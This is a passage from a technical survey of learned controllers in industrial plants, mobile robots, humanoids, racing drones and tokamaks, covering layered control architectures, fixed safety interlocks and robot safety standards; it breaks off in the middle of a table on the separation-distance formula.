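In early 2022 the Japanese company JSR let a learned controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the controller, called this a world first. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. It set two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible from elsewhere in the plant. Rain and snow disturbed the process, and conventional automatic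 control could not compensate, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that the engineers trained the software on a simulator rather than on the real column, and checked its behaviour against past and live plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering by hand the ones they accepted, before the software moved the valves itself. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant, said that the model "was never the only safety barrier". Written rules limited what it could do, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time.

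JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after almost a year of further testing (Yokogawa, 2023). By the time Sakura spoke at a Yokogawa conference in 2026, the controller had run for more than four years, through seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C. Sakura reported about 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control and no problems caused by the model.

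In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several learned controllers jointly run the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas with amine, a chemical that absorbs them. The company introduced them in three phases, again after training on a simulator, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Early results showed that the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, and needed fewer manual interventions. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

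Both plants fit the claim that learned systems can make the slower decisions while fixed protection handles emergencies. At the JSR column, operators had been moving the valves about every 15 minutes, so a person had ample time to notice and reverse a bad decision. But Sakura's team chose that task because conventional control could not do it well, not because it was slow, and they deliberately left alone the loops where conventional control worked.

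Having time to intervene also did not ensure that operators knew when to do so. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the software, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it, but they may become less able to take over manually as they lose practice at a task they once performed every 15 minutes.

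The savings figures come from companies with an interest in the product, and the operating record is short by the standards of process safety. If serious faults in the controller occurred at random, four years without one would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as three every four years. The other layers of protection make this uncertainty tolerable. Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years, and they design the protection accordingly. They can include a learned controller in the same calculation as another possible cause of an accident, but four years on one column is too short to show that it fails dangerously no more than once in 11 years.

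### Running closer to the trip point

The usual calculation takes the frequency of each cause as given, but an optimiser might raise it by running the plant nearer a limit, where plants often save energy or make more product. Yokogawa notes that advanced process control, an older method based on mathematical models, reduces fluctuations and so lets a plant run closer to the limits of its performance. The same applies to a learned controller. The JSR controller keeps the column's level within 5 per cent of its target, and the staff would like it to stay within 2 per cent, which would let them move the target nearer a limit if doing so saved money.

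On Akintoye and Harrow's column, normal pressure is 0.3 bar below the trip point. If pressure rose at the assumed 0.5 bar a minute, a disturbance would cause a trip in 36 seconds. If an optimiser held the pressure at 0.8 barg instead of 0.6, that would fall to 12 seconds, and the control system would have less chance to recover. The interlock would still have 8.8 minutes to act, but it would probably have to act more often. If the interlock fails once in 100 demands, and demands rise from one every ten years to one a year, accidents would rise from one in 1,000 years to one in 100. An optimiser that also ran the column harder could make pressure rise faster and so shorten the interlock's time, from 8.8 minutes to 4.4 at 1 bar a minute.

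Whether a learned controller behaves this way depends partly on what its training rewards. Suppose that running near the limit saves $50 of steam an hour and a trip costs $300,000. Running there is worthwhile only if it causes less than one extra trip every 6,000 hours (250 days). A controller trained to save steam, with no penalty for trips, would not account for this trade-off. It could drive the plant towards its interlocks without breaking a rule, and the problem would be hidden because the interlocks would still shut the plant down safely.

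The evidence from the JSR column is mildly reassuring, since a steady level was one of the controller's goals and the column ran through the first 35 days without a manual takeover. Control Global reports steam savings and stability in the following years, but gives no count of alarms or trips. A plant introducing a learned optimiser could record alarms and trips before and after the change, and could use written limits to keep the optimiser a fixed distance from each trip point. Engineers would have to base that distance on the speed of the worst disturbance, which is hard to judge from the optimiser's average performance.

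## Mobile robots: from subsumption to three-layer control

In a chemical plant, a fast interlock can overrule the slower controller. One influential design for mobile robots instead lets slower, higher layers override the lowest and fastest layer, which keeps the robot from hitting things.

Until the mid-1980s, most robot software turned sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, made a plan from the model and then carried out the plan. Planning took so long that the surroundings could change before it finished, and an unexpected result at one step could make the remaining steps wrong. Erann Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase a robot that has taken a wrong turn and press its emergency stop.

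### How subsumption works

The roboticist Rodney Brooks instead divided control by task. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) defines eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. Higher levels add maps, plans and reasoning about how objects behave. By then Brooks had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

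The builder first makes a complete control system for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it. A second layer then adds level 1, and later layers add higher levels in the same way. The robot therefore works as soon as the first layer exists, whereas a chain of processing stages cannot run until every stage is built.

Each layer consists of small modules that exchange messages over wires. A module is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when messages arrive or time passes. None of Brooks's modules needed more than 16 states. The modules share no memory, and each input keeps only the latest message, so messages often get lost.

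A higher layer intervenes by attaching a wire to a module below. Inhibition blocks the module's output for a set period. Suppression replaces the module's usual input messages with the higher layer's own for a set period. Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture because higher layers subsume the roles of lower ones.

### One obstacle

At level 0, the robot maps nearby objects with sonar, which measures distance by echo. The software treats each object as repelling the robot with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and it adds up these forces. If the total becomes significant, a module called Runaway sends a command to move away. Another module, called Collide, sends a halt signal if something is directly ahead.

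Level 1 adds a module called Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and one called Avoid, which bends that heading around obstacles. Suppose the heading counts as a pull of strength 1, and an object *d* metres away pushes with strength 1/*d*². Wander picks straight ahead, and a box stands 1 metre away, 45 degrees to the right. Avoid then works as follows:

1. It waits until both the heading and the total force have arrived.
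2. It adds them. The box pushes the robot 0.71 backwards and 0.71 to the left, and the heading pulls it 1 forwards. The sum is 0.29 forwards and 0.71 to the left, which points 67.5 degrees left of the original heading.
3. It checks whether the movement is worth making. Brooks's version ignores any that would take less than a second.
4. It sends the motors a command to turn and move, and goes back to waiting.

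If the box were 2 metres away, its push would be 0.25 and the robot would turn by only 12 degrees.

Runaway uses the force from the box but not the heading, so on its own it would send the robot backwards and to the left. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's, so the robot goes round the box. Avoid does not suppress the halt signal from Collide, which can still stop the robot.

The method fails when the forces nearly cancel. If a sonar error led level 2 to choose a goal beyond a wall, the robot usually ended up where the pull of the goal matched the push of the wall. The avoid module then sent no command, and the robot sat still until another level 2 module detected that the robot was idle and began searching for a new route.

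### When a higher layer is late

In Brooks's design, a higher layer can override a lower one only by sending replacement messages. If it cannot produce them in time, the lower layers "will still produce sensible results", although the robot will be less capable. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, describe a similar fallback in animals. A cat or rat without its cerebral cortex still searches for food, and fights or escapes when attacked, but does so clumsily.

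The fallback takes time because suppression lasts for a set period. Suppose each command from Avoid blocks Runaway for 2 seconds, and Avoid crashes just after sending one. Someone walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second would cover 2 metres before Runaway could react. A designer would have to add the suppression period to the lower layer's response time.

A more serious weakness is that the argument covers a higher layer that sends commands late or not at all, but not one that sends wrong commands on time. If Avoid sent bad commands often enough, Runaway would never regain control. Brooks's robot ran for several hours without hitting anything, but he noted that the moving obstacles had deliberately moved slowly.

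### Which layer should override the other?

In the resin plant, the interlock closes the feed valve at 100 °C whatever command the learned controller is sending. If the plant used subsumption, with the learned controller as the higher layer, the controller could replace "close" with "stay open" for as long as it kept sending messages. The interlock's rule would be as fixed and well tested as before, but it would no longer protect the tank, because being fixed does not give a rule authority over the learned controller.

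Brooks had a good reason to let the higher layers override Runaway. With level 0 alone, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there, and two people could herd it through a doorway by walking towards it. Under level 2 it could squeeze between closely spaced obstacles to reach a goal. If Runaway had always prevailed, it would probably have kept the robot out of these gaps, which a process engineer would call a spurious trip.

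Which layer should prevail depends on the layers' speed, on how often the fast layer would act needlessly, and on how much harm would follow if it did not act. A slow robot that bumps into a box, for example, does little damage. An interlock can override other controls because engineers set it to act rarely. Similarly, the collide module halts the robot only when something is directly ahead, so leaving its halt signal in force restricted the robot's movement only slightly.

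Others have used the name "subsumption" for the reverse of Brooks's order. Teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016) use it for Luc Steels's simulated robots that gather rocks on Mars, in which the lowest behaviour, obstacle avoidance, has the highest priority. *Subsumption and fuzzy-logic, experiments in behavior-based control of mobile robots* also reverses Brooks's order, on a wheeled robot. It reports better navigation when behaviours blend commands using fuzzy logic, but this is not evidence for the reversal itself.

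Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone experimented with subsumption and published their criticisms in 1991. In a passage that Gat quotes, Hartley wrote, "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels." He added that it could be completely artificial to call one behaviour higher than another. His main complaint was that upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behaviour means redesigning the whole controller. If so, Brooks's rule against altering the lowest layer was partly a necessity, because changing it would stop the layers above from working properly.

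Priority need not depend on a layer's position. Prescott and colleagues propose that in vertebrates the basal ganglia, a group of central brain structures, select between competing actions, and they suggest giving robots a similar switch.

### Herbert, Tooth and Rocky III

The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed to collect drink cans in an office. Connell's report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes more than 40 independent behaviours spread over 24 processors. Gat calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of it completing a can retrieval without a fault. He suggests that subsumption offered no way to manage so much complexity.

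Tooth, finished in 1989, was a much simpler robot. Its two small processors each had about 2,000 bytes of memory. It searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. A year later, Rocky III used the same control method to do a similar job outdoors. Both ran dozens of trials without failing.

The control method was layered. The higher layers supplied input or advice instead of replacing the lower layers' results, and the lower layers worked out the commands. This left more authority with the fast layers than subsumption did, since a low-level behaviour could take the advice into account and still steer away from a wall.

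The comparison is weak evidence that advice works better than suppression. As Gat acknowledges, Herbert had a much harder task and found its cans with a laser-based vision system. Gat also designed one of subsumption's successors. Neither Tooth nor Rocky III could switch to a new task unless someone rewrote its program.

### Three layers and their time limits

Around 1991, at least three groups arrived at similar designs while trying to make it easier to give robots new tasks. Each design had a controller, a planner (which Gat calls the deliberator) and a sequencer connecting the two. Gat's version is ATLANTIS. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, by Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, describes a related design called 3T. The table combines Gat's time limits with the cycle times that Bonasso and colleagues give for 3T.

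| Layer | Job | Limit on computing time | Cycle time in 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Turns sensor readings into motor commands | Each pass finishes within a fixed time, short enough for stable control | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | Chooses which behaviour the controller runs | No computation that is long compared with how fast the surroundings change | Tenths of a second |
| Deliberator | Plans and searches | None; the robot may change behaviour several times before an answer arrives | Seconds to tens of seconds |

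Bonasso and colleagues simulated a robot that repairs a space station. The planner lists the day's jobs and the order of the sites. At each site the sequencer picks a routine, such as attaching by magnet if the surface contains iron and by gripper if it does not, and the bottom layer moves the arms. If an attachment point fails, the sequencer chooses another from a list. If the new point also suits the next job, the planner can cancel a move. In 3T the planner passes plans down to the sequencer, while in ATLANTIS the sequencer calls on the deliberator, the slowest layer, when it needs an answer, so the deliberator's output is closer to advice than to commands.

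Gat defines "fast" and "slow" relative to how quickly the surroundings change. A two-second route search is slow in a crowded corridor but fast in a warehouse where nothing moves for an hour. Gat accepts that a planner could run inside the controller if the surroundings changed slowly enough or the planner were fast enough, but in the 1990s he thought nobody could build one fast enough for realistic surroundings. Trained networks now control the whole bodies of humanoid robots in fast loops, and they avoid this problem because most of the slow computation happens during training.

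The time limits were also weaker than those of an interlock. Bonasso and colleagues could request that a behaviour run at a certain frequency but could not enforce it, because their software had no way to interrupt one that overran. They said none of their tasks had needed a guaranteed frequency.

In the 3T architecture, time was the first of four grounds for assigning a task to a layer. The others were how much data the task needs, which layer already has suitable tools, and whether people must be able to change the task while the robot runs. For example, a 3T robot at NASA's Johnson Space Center recognised people by feeding images of their faces to a neural network. The network was in the bottom layer, where large amounts of data such as images could pass quickly between behaviours. The upper layers consisted of hand-written routines and conventional planners, so 3T is not evidence that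 learned systems suit the slower decisions.

### Speed or memory?

Gat also offers a rival explanation for the three layers, based on memory. The controller stores little or no information, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future. Stored information is risky because the world may no longer match it. But without memory, a wall the robot just detected can seem to vanish when sonar glances off its smooth surface and returns no echo. Gat (1993) concludes in *On the Role of Stored Internal State* that stored information may guide a robot's actions but should not control them directly.

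Alfred, a robot that Gat entered in a 1993 contest, allows a test of the speed and memory explanations. In the first event, it had to leave a furnished office through a door that could be in any of three places. Alfred headed for one place, and if it was not outside when a time limit expired, it tried the next. Choosing the next place takes almost no computing, so the controller could have done it fast enough. Gat put the job in the sequencer, which fits the memory explanation, because the robot had to remember which places it had tried, and a faster computer would not have changed that.

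Alfred's wandering routine supports the same conclusion. It was fast enough to run alongside the controller's other code, but Gat says it should count as part of the sequencer because it used stored information to make abrupt changes in behaviour. Gat also objects to a different design, in which engineers work out the right action for every possible state in advance. His objections, which again concern information more than speed, are that the robot often can't tell which state it is in and that the design ignores what the robot has already done.

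The second event suggests that speed, rather than memory, determines which layer a computation belongs in. Alfred had a map of a maze but not its own starting position. It followed a wall and recorded each turn, and the deliberator searched the map for a matching sequence. Gat's memory rule would place this matching in the sequencer, because a record of turns is a memory of the past. Gat put it in the deliberator, apparently because it required a search. He also says that slow vision software may belong in the deliberator when computing power is limited, although it describes the present. On a faster computer, the same software could move down a layer.

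Memory therefore seems to explain the boundary between controller and sequencer better than speed does, while speed better explains the boundary between sequencer and deliberator. The evidence comes mostly from one robot, and Gat made an exception for urgency. When Alfred hit something, its motors kept straining against the obstacle until it backed away. Gat would ideally have handled backing away in the sequencer, but he put it in the controller so that it would happen sooner.

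The two explanations also overlap, because stored information often becomes unreliable as it ages. Gat allowed the controller to store information as long as that information expired after a fixed time. While following a wall, the robot Alfred ignored any sonar reading that suddenly put the wall much farther away and used its last good reading instead. It stopped if it travelled more than 2 metres without a new good reading.

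### Who could stop Alfred?

Alfred's controller, the fast layer, always ran a short safety rule. The rule slowed the robot when an obstacle was near and, like an interlock, stopped it when one was very close, regardless of the heading the slower sequencer had chosen. When an obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing between left and right, so the sequencer set the direction of the turn.

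Alfred's safety rule would not count as an independent protection layer in a chemical plant. It used the same sonars as the rest of the robot's navigation, so both could miss a wall that returned no echo. Motor current separately indicated a collision, but only after the robot had hit something. Robots that share a workspace with people need safety-rated stops that work before contact.

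## Humanoids, racing drones and fusion plasmas: learned control in fast loops

Alfred's fastest layer followed hand-written rules. Several newer machines instead use a trained network in their fastest layer, so quick decisions do not always require fixed rules.

### Helix 02

Helix 02, which the American company Figure introduced in 2026, controls a humanoid robot with three learned layers. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes them as follows.

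| Layer | Steps per second | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Fewest (no number given) | Views of the scene, instructions in words | Goals, encoded as numbers |
| System 1 | 200 | System 2's goals, head and palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors, joint positions | A target for every joint |
| System 0 | 1,000 | System 1's targets, the state of the joints, the motion of the robot's base | Commands to the actuators that move the joints |

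System 0 keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, with over 200,000 environments running in parallel, to copy more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The network has 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. System 1's targets reach the joints only through System 0, whereas in Brooks's robots a higher layer could suppress the lowest one.

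In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, completing 61 actions in four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. The demonstration is good evidence that a learned layer running 1,000 times a second can balance a robot, but it doesn't show how often the robot falls.

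### Why a network can be fast

A simple trained network multiplies its inputs by numbers learned in training, layer by layer, and does the same amount of arithmetic for every input. Unlike the planners that Gat and Musliner worked with, it doesn't search when it runs.

A racing drone from Delft University of Technology shows how little arithmetic this can be. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe a network with 24 inputs, three layers of 64 artificial neurons and four outputs, one for each motor. The number of multiplications per step is:

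(24 × 64) + (64 × 64) + (64 × 64) + (64 × 4) = 9,984

The network runs 500 times a second on a small processor that completes 480 million cycles a second. That leaves 960,000 cycles for each step, or about 96 for each multiplication.

Large models cannot run this fast on a robot's computer. According to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, the first version of Helix used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, with about 7 billion parameters. This model ran 7 to 9 times a second. One pass through a model of that size takes roughly 700 times as much arithmetic as a pass through System 0. A language model that writes out its reasoning needs one pass for each word or part of a word, so its response time also depends on how much it writes.

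Two learned systems can therefore divide control between them by timescale. Patel, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Layered Architecture for Adaptive, Distributed and Continuous Control*, trained such a pair for simulated control tasks. In one version, a slow network chooses an action that lasts for several steps, and a fast network adds a correction at each step. They penalised the fast network for every correction so that it would act only when needed, and suggested its interventions could be used to identify emergencies. Neither network can overrule the other, because the final command is the sum of their outputs. In the trained pair, one fixed rule cancels any correction too small to matter, and another keeps the sum within the permitted range.

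The same division can extend beyond the machine. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, describes controllers that combine quick but less accurate estimates from an onboard network with accurate but delayed ones from a larger network in a data centre.

### Racing drones

In drone racing, pilots wear headsets showing video from a small four-rotor aircraft and steer it through a series of gates. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first learned system to match champions, and its races against three of them. Swift's perception software, which included a network that recognised gates, estimated the drone's position and motion from a camera and motion sensors. A separate two-layer control network turned that estimate into a total thrust and rates of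 rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives. Kaufmann's team trained the control network by trial and error in simulation, then refined it in a simulator corrected with data from real flights.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races. It lost four by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. Swift took 40 milliseconds to act on what it sensed, while expert pilots took 220 on average. At 22 metres a second, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220, so a supervisor would often see a bad command only after the drone had hit the gate.

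Swift still used a separate low-level controller to turn its commands into motor speeds. The Delft team removed that controller, partly because conventional ones become unpredictable when the motors are near their maximum. Their network commands the motors directly and can take a motor from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds. They trained it in simulation, varying properties such as drag and motor response, often by 40 or 50 per cent, so that it would work on a real drone that differed from the simulated one.

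In April 2025, the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It used a single camera and no external tracking, and reached 28 metres a second on the competition track. These wins overstate its reliability. The team's most cautious network completed 38 of 43 flights, although most of the failures came from development or hardware problems. A faster network, which won the main time trial, completed five of seven flights.

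Both of the faster network's crashes happened because hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer beyond its range, and the drone lost track of its position. The remedy was a hand-written rule that replaces the measured acceleration with a physics model's prediction when the two differ by more than 22 metres per second squared. With this rule, the network completed all three of its flights. A fast learned controller can therefore depend on fixed rules to keep its inputs accurate, even when no fixed rule limits its output.

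The Delft drone could not detect other drones, and it flew into one in a race between four AI systems. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a network to race against several other drones. It receives the drone's own state and the relative position and speed of every competitor, and produces thrust and rotation commands 50 times a second. Their system is less self-contained than the Delft drone because the network runs on a desktop computer and 42 cameras around the arena track the drones. A low-level controller on board carries out the network's commands.

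The network learned by racing in simulation against its own earlier versions and 20 other networks, some of which ignored their opponents. It then completed all five real one-against-one races with a five-time Swiss champion, who completed an average of 53 per cent of the course before crashing. When he raced against three drones under learned control, they completed an average of 92 per cent of the course and he completed 58 per cent. He usually trailed and took greater risks to catch up.

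In simulated races with up to eight drones, the improved network had an average crash rate of 23 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for networks trained to fly alone. With eight drones on the track, however, it completed only 56 per cent of the course on average. *On Your Own*, a 2025 paper on professional-level racing without external tracking, still lists ensuring safety as an open research question.

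### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for its electrons to separate from its atoms. Coils around the ring must continually adjust the field to keep the plasma in position. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled the coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network receives sensor measurements and the desired plasma shape and current, and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

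Training used two networks. A small one, the actor, learned in a simulator to control the coils, while a much larger one, the critic, estimated how well each action would turn out. Only the actor had to run on the real machine with a guaranteed response time, so the critic could be slow and complex. This is another way to use a large network that is too slow for the fast loop, since it can help train a small network that runs there instead.

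The controller produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. In the basic test, the typical error in the plasma's boundary was 0.75 centimetres. In a harder test, the plasma's vertical position was unstable, with a growth rate of 1.4 kilohertz. At that rate, an uncorrected displacement doubles in about half a millisecond, or five steps of the controller, which is too fast for a person to correct.

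Later work made the method more practical. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65 per cent better shape accuracy in simulation, at least three times faster training for new tasks, and new experiments on TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the method to controlling the shape and position of high-performance plasmas in DIII-D, a larger American tokamak. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) describes a controller deployed at DIII-D that uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from data already recorded.

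*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addressed a task closer to protection. A tearing instability breaks up the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma. Training a controller to avoid this instability does not guarantee that it will never occur.

### When the answer arrives late

The same amount of arithmetic can take different amounts of time, because programs that share a computer compete for its processors and memory. Graphics processors, which run most large networks, make the problem worse. Their makers design them for good average speed, and delays can vary widely when several networks share one. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, measured how much delays can vary even without a graphics processor.

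In one experiment, a neural network with only 769 parameters drove a motorised arm to keep a pendulum upright. The network ran under Linux, a general-purpose operating system, and the motor needed a command every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 measurements, the time from sending the pendulum's state to receiving the network's answer ranged from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds. The arithmetic was the same each time, so the nearly fourteenfold variation must have come from the surrounding hardware and software. The slowest answer arrived with less than 1 per cent of the period to spare, and measurements alone cannot rule out a later answer missing the deadline.

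Their remedy was to isolate the critical part. A hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into separate virtual ones, gave the network three processor cores and the safety functions a fourth. Only the safety side could read the sensors or drive the motor. Every 2 milliseconds it made two checks:

1. Had a fresh command arrived from the network?
2. Was the pendulum still in a state from which a simple backup controller could recover it?

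For the second check, the monitor combined the two angles and their speeds into one number, which was 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the region the team had calculated as recoverable. The monitor computed this number in less than half a microsecond. If either check failed, the backup took over, so a late network could not delay the protection. The network regained control only when the number fell below 0.1.

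Xu and colleagues question whether every deadline needs to be treated so strictly, since a late command matters less when a machine is steady than during a sharp manoeuvre. They propose calculating how far late commands could push the machine from its intended path. Suppose a controller with a 4-millisecond period may miss at most three deadlines in a row, and the motor repeats its last command after each miss. One command could then stay in effect for 16 milliseconds, and the designer would check that the machine stays within its limits for that long. This method would allow the use of a less predictable computer, but it requires a good model of the machine and a reliable bound on the number of misses.

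### Performing a task and guaranteeing a limit

Proving that a controller will answer on time does not prove that its answer will be safe. In *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*, Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020) noted that engineers had many tools for bounding a program's longest running time but needed to develop similar ones for bounding how poor a learned component's output could be. They said this would take a large effort. An engineer might therefore be able to prove that the Delft network always answers within 2 milliseconds, but not that its answer will keep the drone from hitting a wall.

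The drones, the humanoid and the tokamak show that fast control can be learned. They are much weaker evidence that learned control can replace fixed protection, because their designers mostly trained the networks to stay within limits without requiring a guarantee that they would.

| System | Limits encouraged in training | Fixed control outside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 | Staying balanced while copying human movement | None described |
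| Delft drone | Penalties for crashes, fast rotation and abrupt motor commands | Checks on sensor data, but no described limit on motor commands |
| Drones of Geles and colleagues | Penalties for collisions and for flying close to others | A low-level controller that carries out the commands |
| TCV tokamak | Simulated runs ended if the plasma or coils passed set limits | A conventional controller that formed the plasma before handing over |
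| Pendulum of Nesti and colleagues | Training runs ended if the pendulum or arm swung too far | A monitor that could replace the network's command |

An early network from the Delft team switched the motors almost exclusively between minimum and maximum power, and they overheated. The team added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands and trained again. The penalty only made such switching less likely, whereas a fixed cap on the change per step would have prevented it in every situation. But a cap would also have slowed the drone's reactions, which is hard to justify in a race where the main consequence of failure is a broken drone.

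In training for TCV, a simulated run similarly ended whenever it passed an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil. The network learned to stay within these limits in the conditions it was trained on, but that does not prove it would do so after a sensor fault or in a plasma the simulator represented badly.

Geles and colleagues make the strongest case for trusting the learned part. Their network avoided collisions without explicit safety constraints, and they argue that such training could make autonomous systems "safe by design rather than by restriction". A separate rule that braked whenever two drones came close would probably trigger often in a crowded race and might itself cause crashes. But their evidence consists of averages, and five races without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. Increasing the penalty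 for flying close made the drones safer but slower, so the team had to choose how much speed to give up for safety.

Nesti and colleagues, by contrast, treated the network as untrustworthy from the start. They tested a wheeled rover in a corridor, using a learned controller to drive it and separate fixed rules that lowered its speed limit near obstacles. To imitate an attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover wove from side to side, but the rules held it to 1.5 metres a second near the walls and 1 metre a second when it came closer, and it reached the end without a collision. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the fixed rules triggered a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

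Fixed protection can also run short of time. To give a strict guarantee for the pendulum, the monitor would have to predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. The team left this prediction out, partly because time and computing power were limited. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of the states from which the pendulum could recover, and on the fact that the problem had never appeared in their experiments.

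Verification is another reason to doubt that fast control should be the last place to use learning. As Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues noted, formal proofs scale badly to large learned models, but the networks in the fastest loops are often small. A proof is far more plausible for the Delft network, which has about 10,000 stored weights, than for a slow model with 7 billion. A useful proof would still need accurate models of the drone and its sensors, which are hard to obtain at racing speeds.

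None of these experiments relied on a learned controller to enforce a limit that protected people. Helix 02 may come closest in practice, because Figure intends its humanoids for homes and workplaces. A humanoid can fall when its power is cut, so an ordinary emergency stop may not make it safe. Anyone nearby would depend partly on System 0 to keep it upright.

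## Robots working near people: safety controllers and stopping distance

In a factory, a separate safety-rated controller is usually responsible for stopping a robot before it hurts someone. This controller has its own sensors, performs a few simple functions, and can stop the motors whatever the main controller commands. Engineers can therefore approve it without verifying the main controller, which may be learned.

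### Inside a safety-rated controller

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop. It works in three steps:

1. Two channels carry the signal from the stop button, and an input module compares them. Either channel can trigger a stop.
2. A fail-safe industrial computer applies a fixed rule to the signal.
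3. Two heavy switches, called contactors, disconnect the motors. If one sticks, the other still cuts the power.

The spare switch helps only if the system detects that one switch has failed before the other fails too. The design therefore monitors itself, and the calculations assume that it detects at least 99 per cent of dangerous faults in the duplicated parts. The estimated rate for the whole chain is 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 15,500 years of continuous running. A cross-check using another standard's method, which assumes that a tenth of failures disable both channels at once, gives one in about 9,200 years. These figures cover random equipment faults but not design mistakes, such as putting a sensor too close to the robot.

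The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions. The safety functions in the new edition include limiting the robot's speed, checking that it is standing still, limiting its stopping time and distance, and preventing an unexpected restart. The standard also has rules for changing the settings of these functions. For example, the software must generate a checksum, a number calculated from the settings that reveals any alteration.

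For most robots, the safety functions must reach "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years. The revision set a lower level for robots whose arms weigh no more than 10 kg, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres a second. That level allows about one dangerous failure in 11 years. The required reliability depends on how much harm the robot could do, so a weak robot gets the lower requirement even if its protection has to act just as quickly.

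### Three ways to stop

The standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories.

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts the power at once, and brakes or friction end the motion | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then the controller cuts the power | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control | On |

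A Category 0 stop relies on the least equipment, because only the switches and any brakes have to keep working. A Category 1 stop can be gentler on a heavy arm and its load, but it needs working motors and control until the arm has stopped. A Category 2 stop lets the robot resume quickly, but the motors could still move the arm, so the safety controller has to keep checking that the arm stays still. All three depend on a stationary machine being safe, with or without power.

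### The separation formula

Some robots work without a fence and must stop before a person can reach them. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops when that distance becomes too short. ISO published a formula for the minimum distance in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) moved most of that document's requirements into the second part of ISO 10218, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the formula is now in a binding annex of that standard. The revised standard also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the tool, the task and the layout, can be safe for collaboration.

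The formula is:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot's arm moves towards the person at 1.0 metres a second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then travels 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
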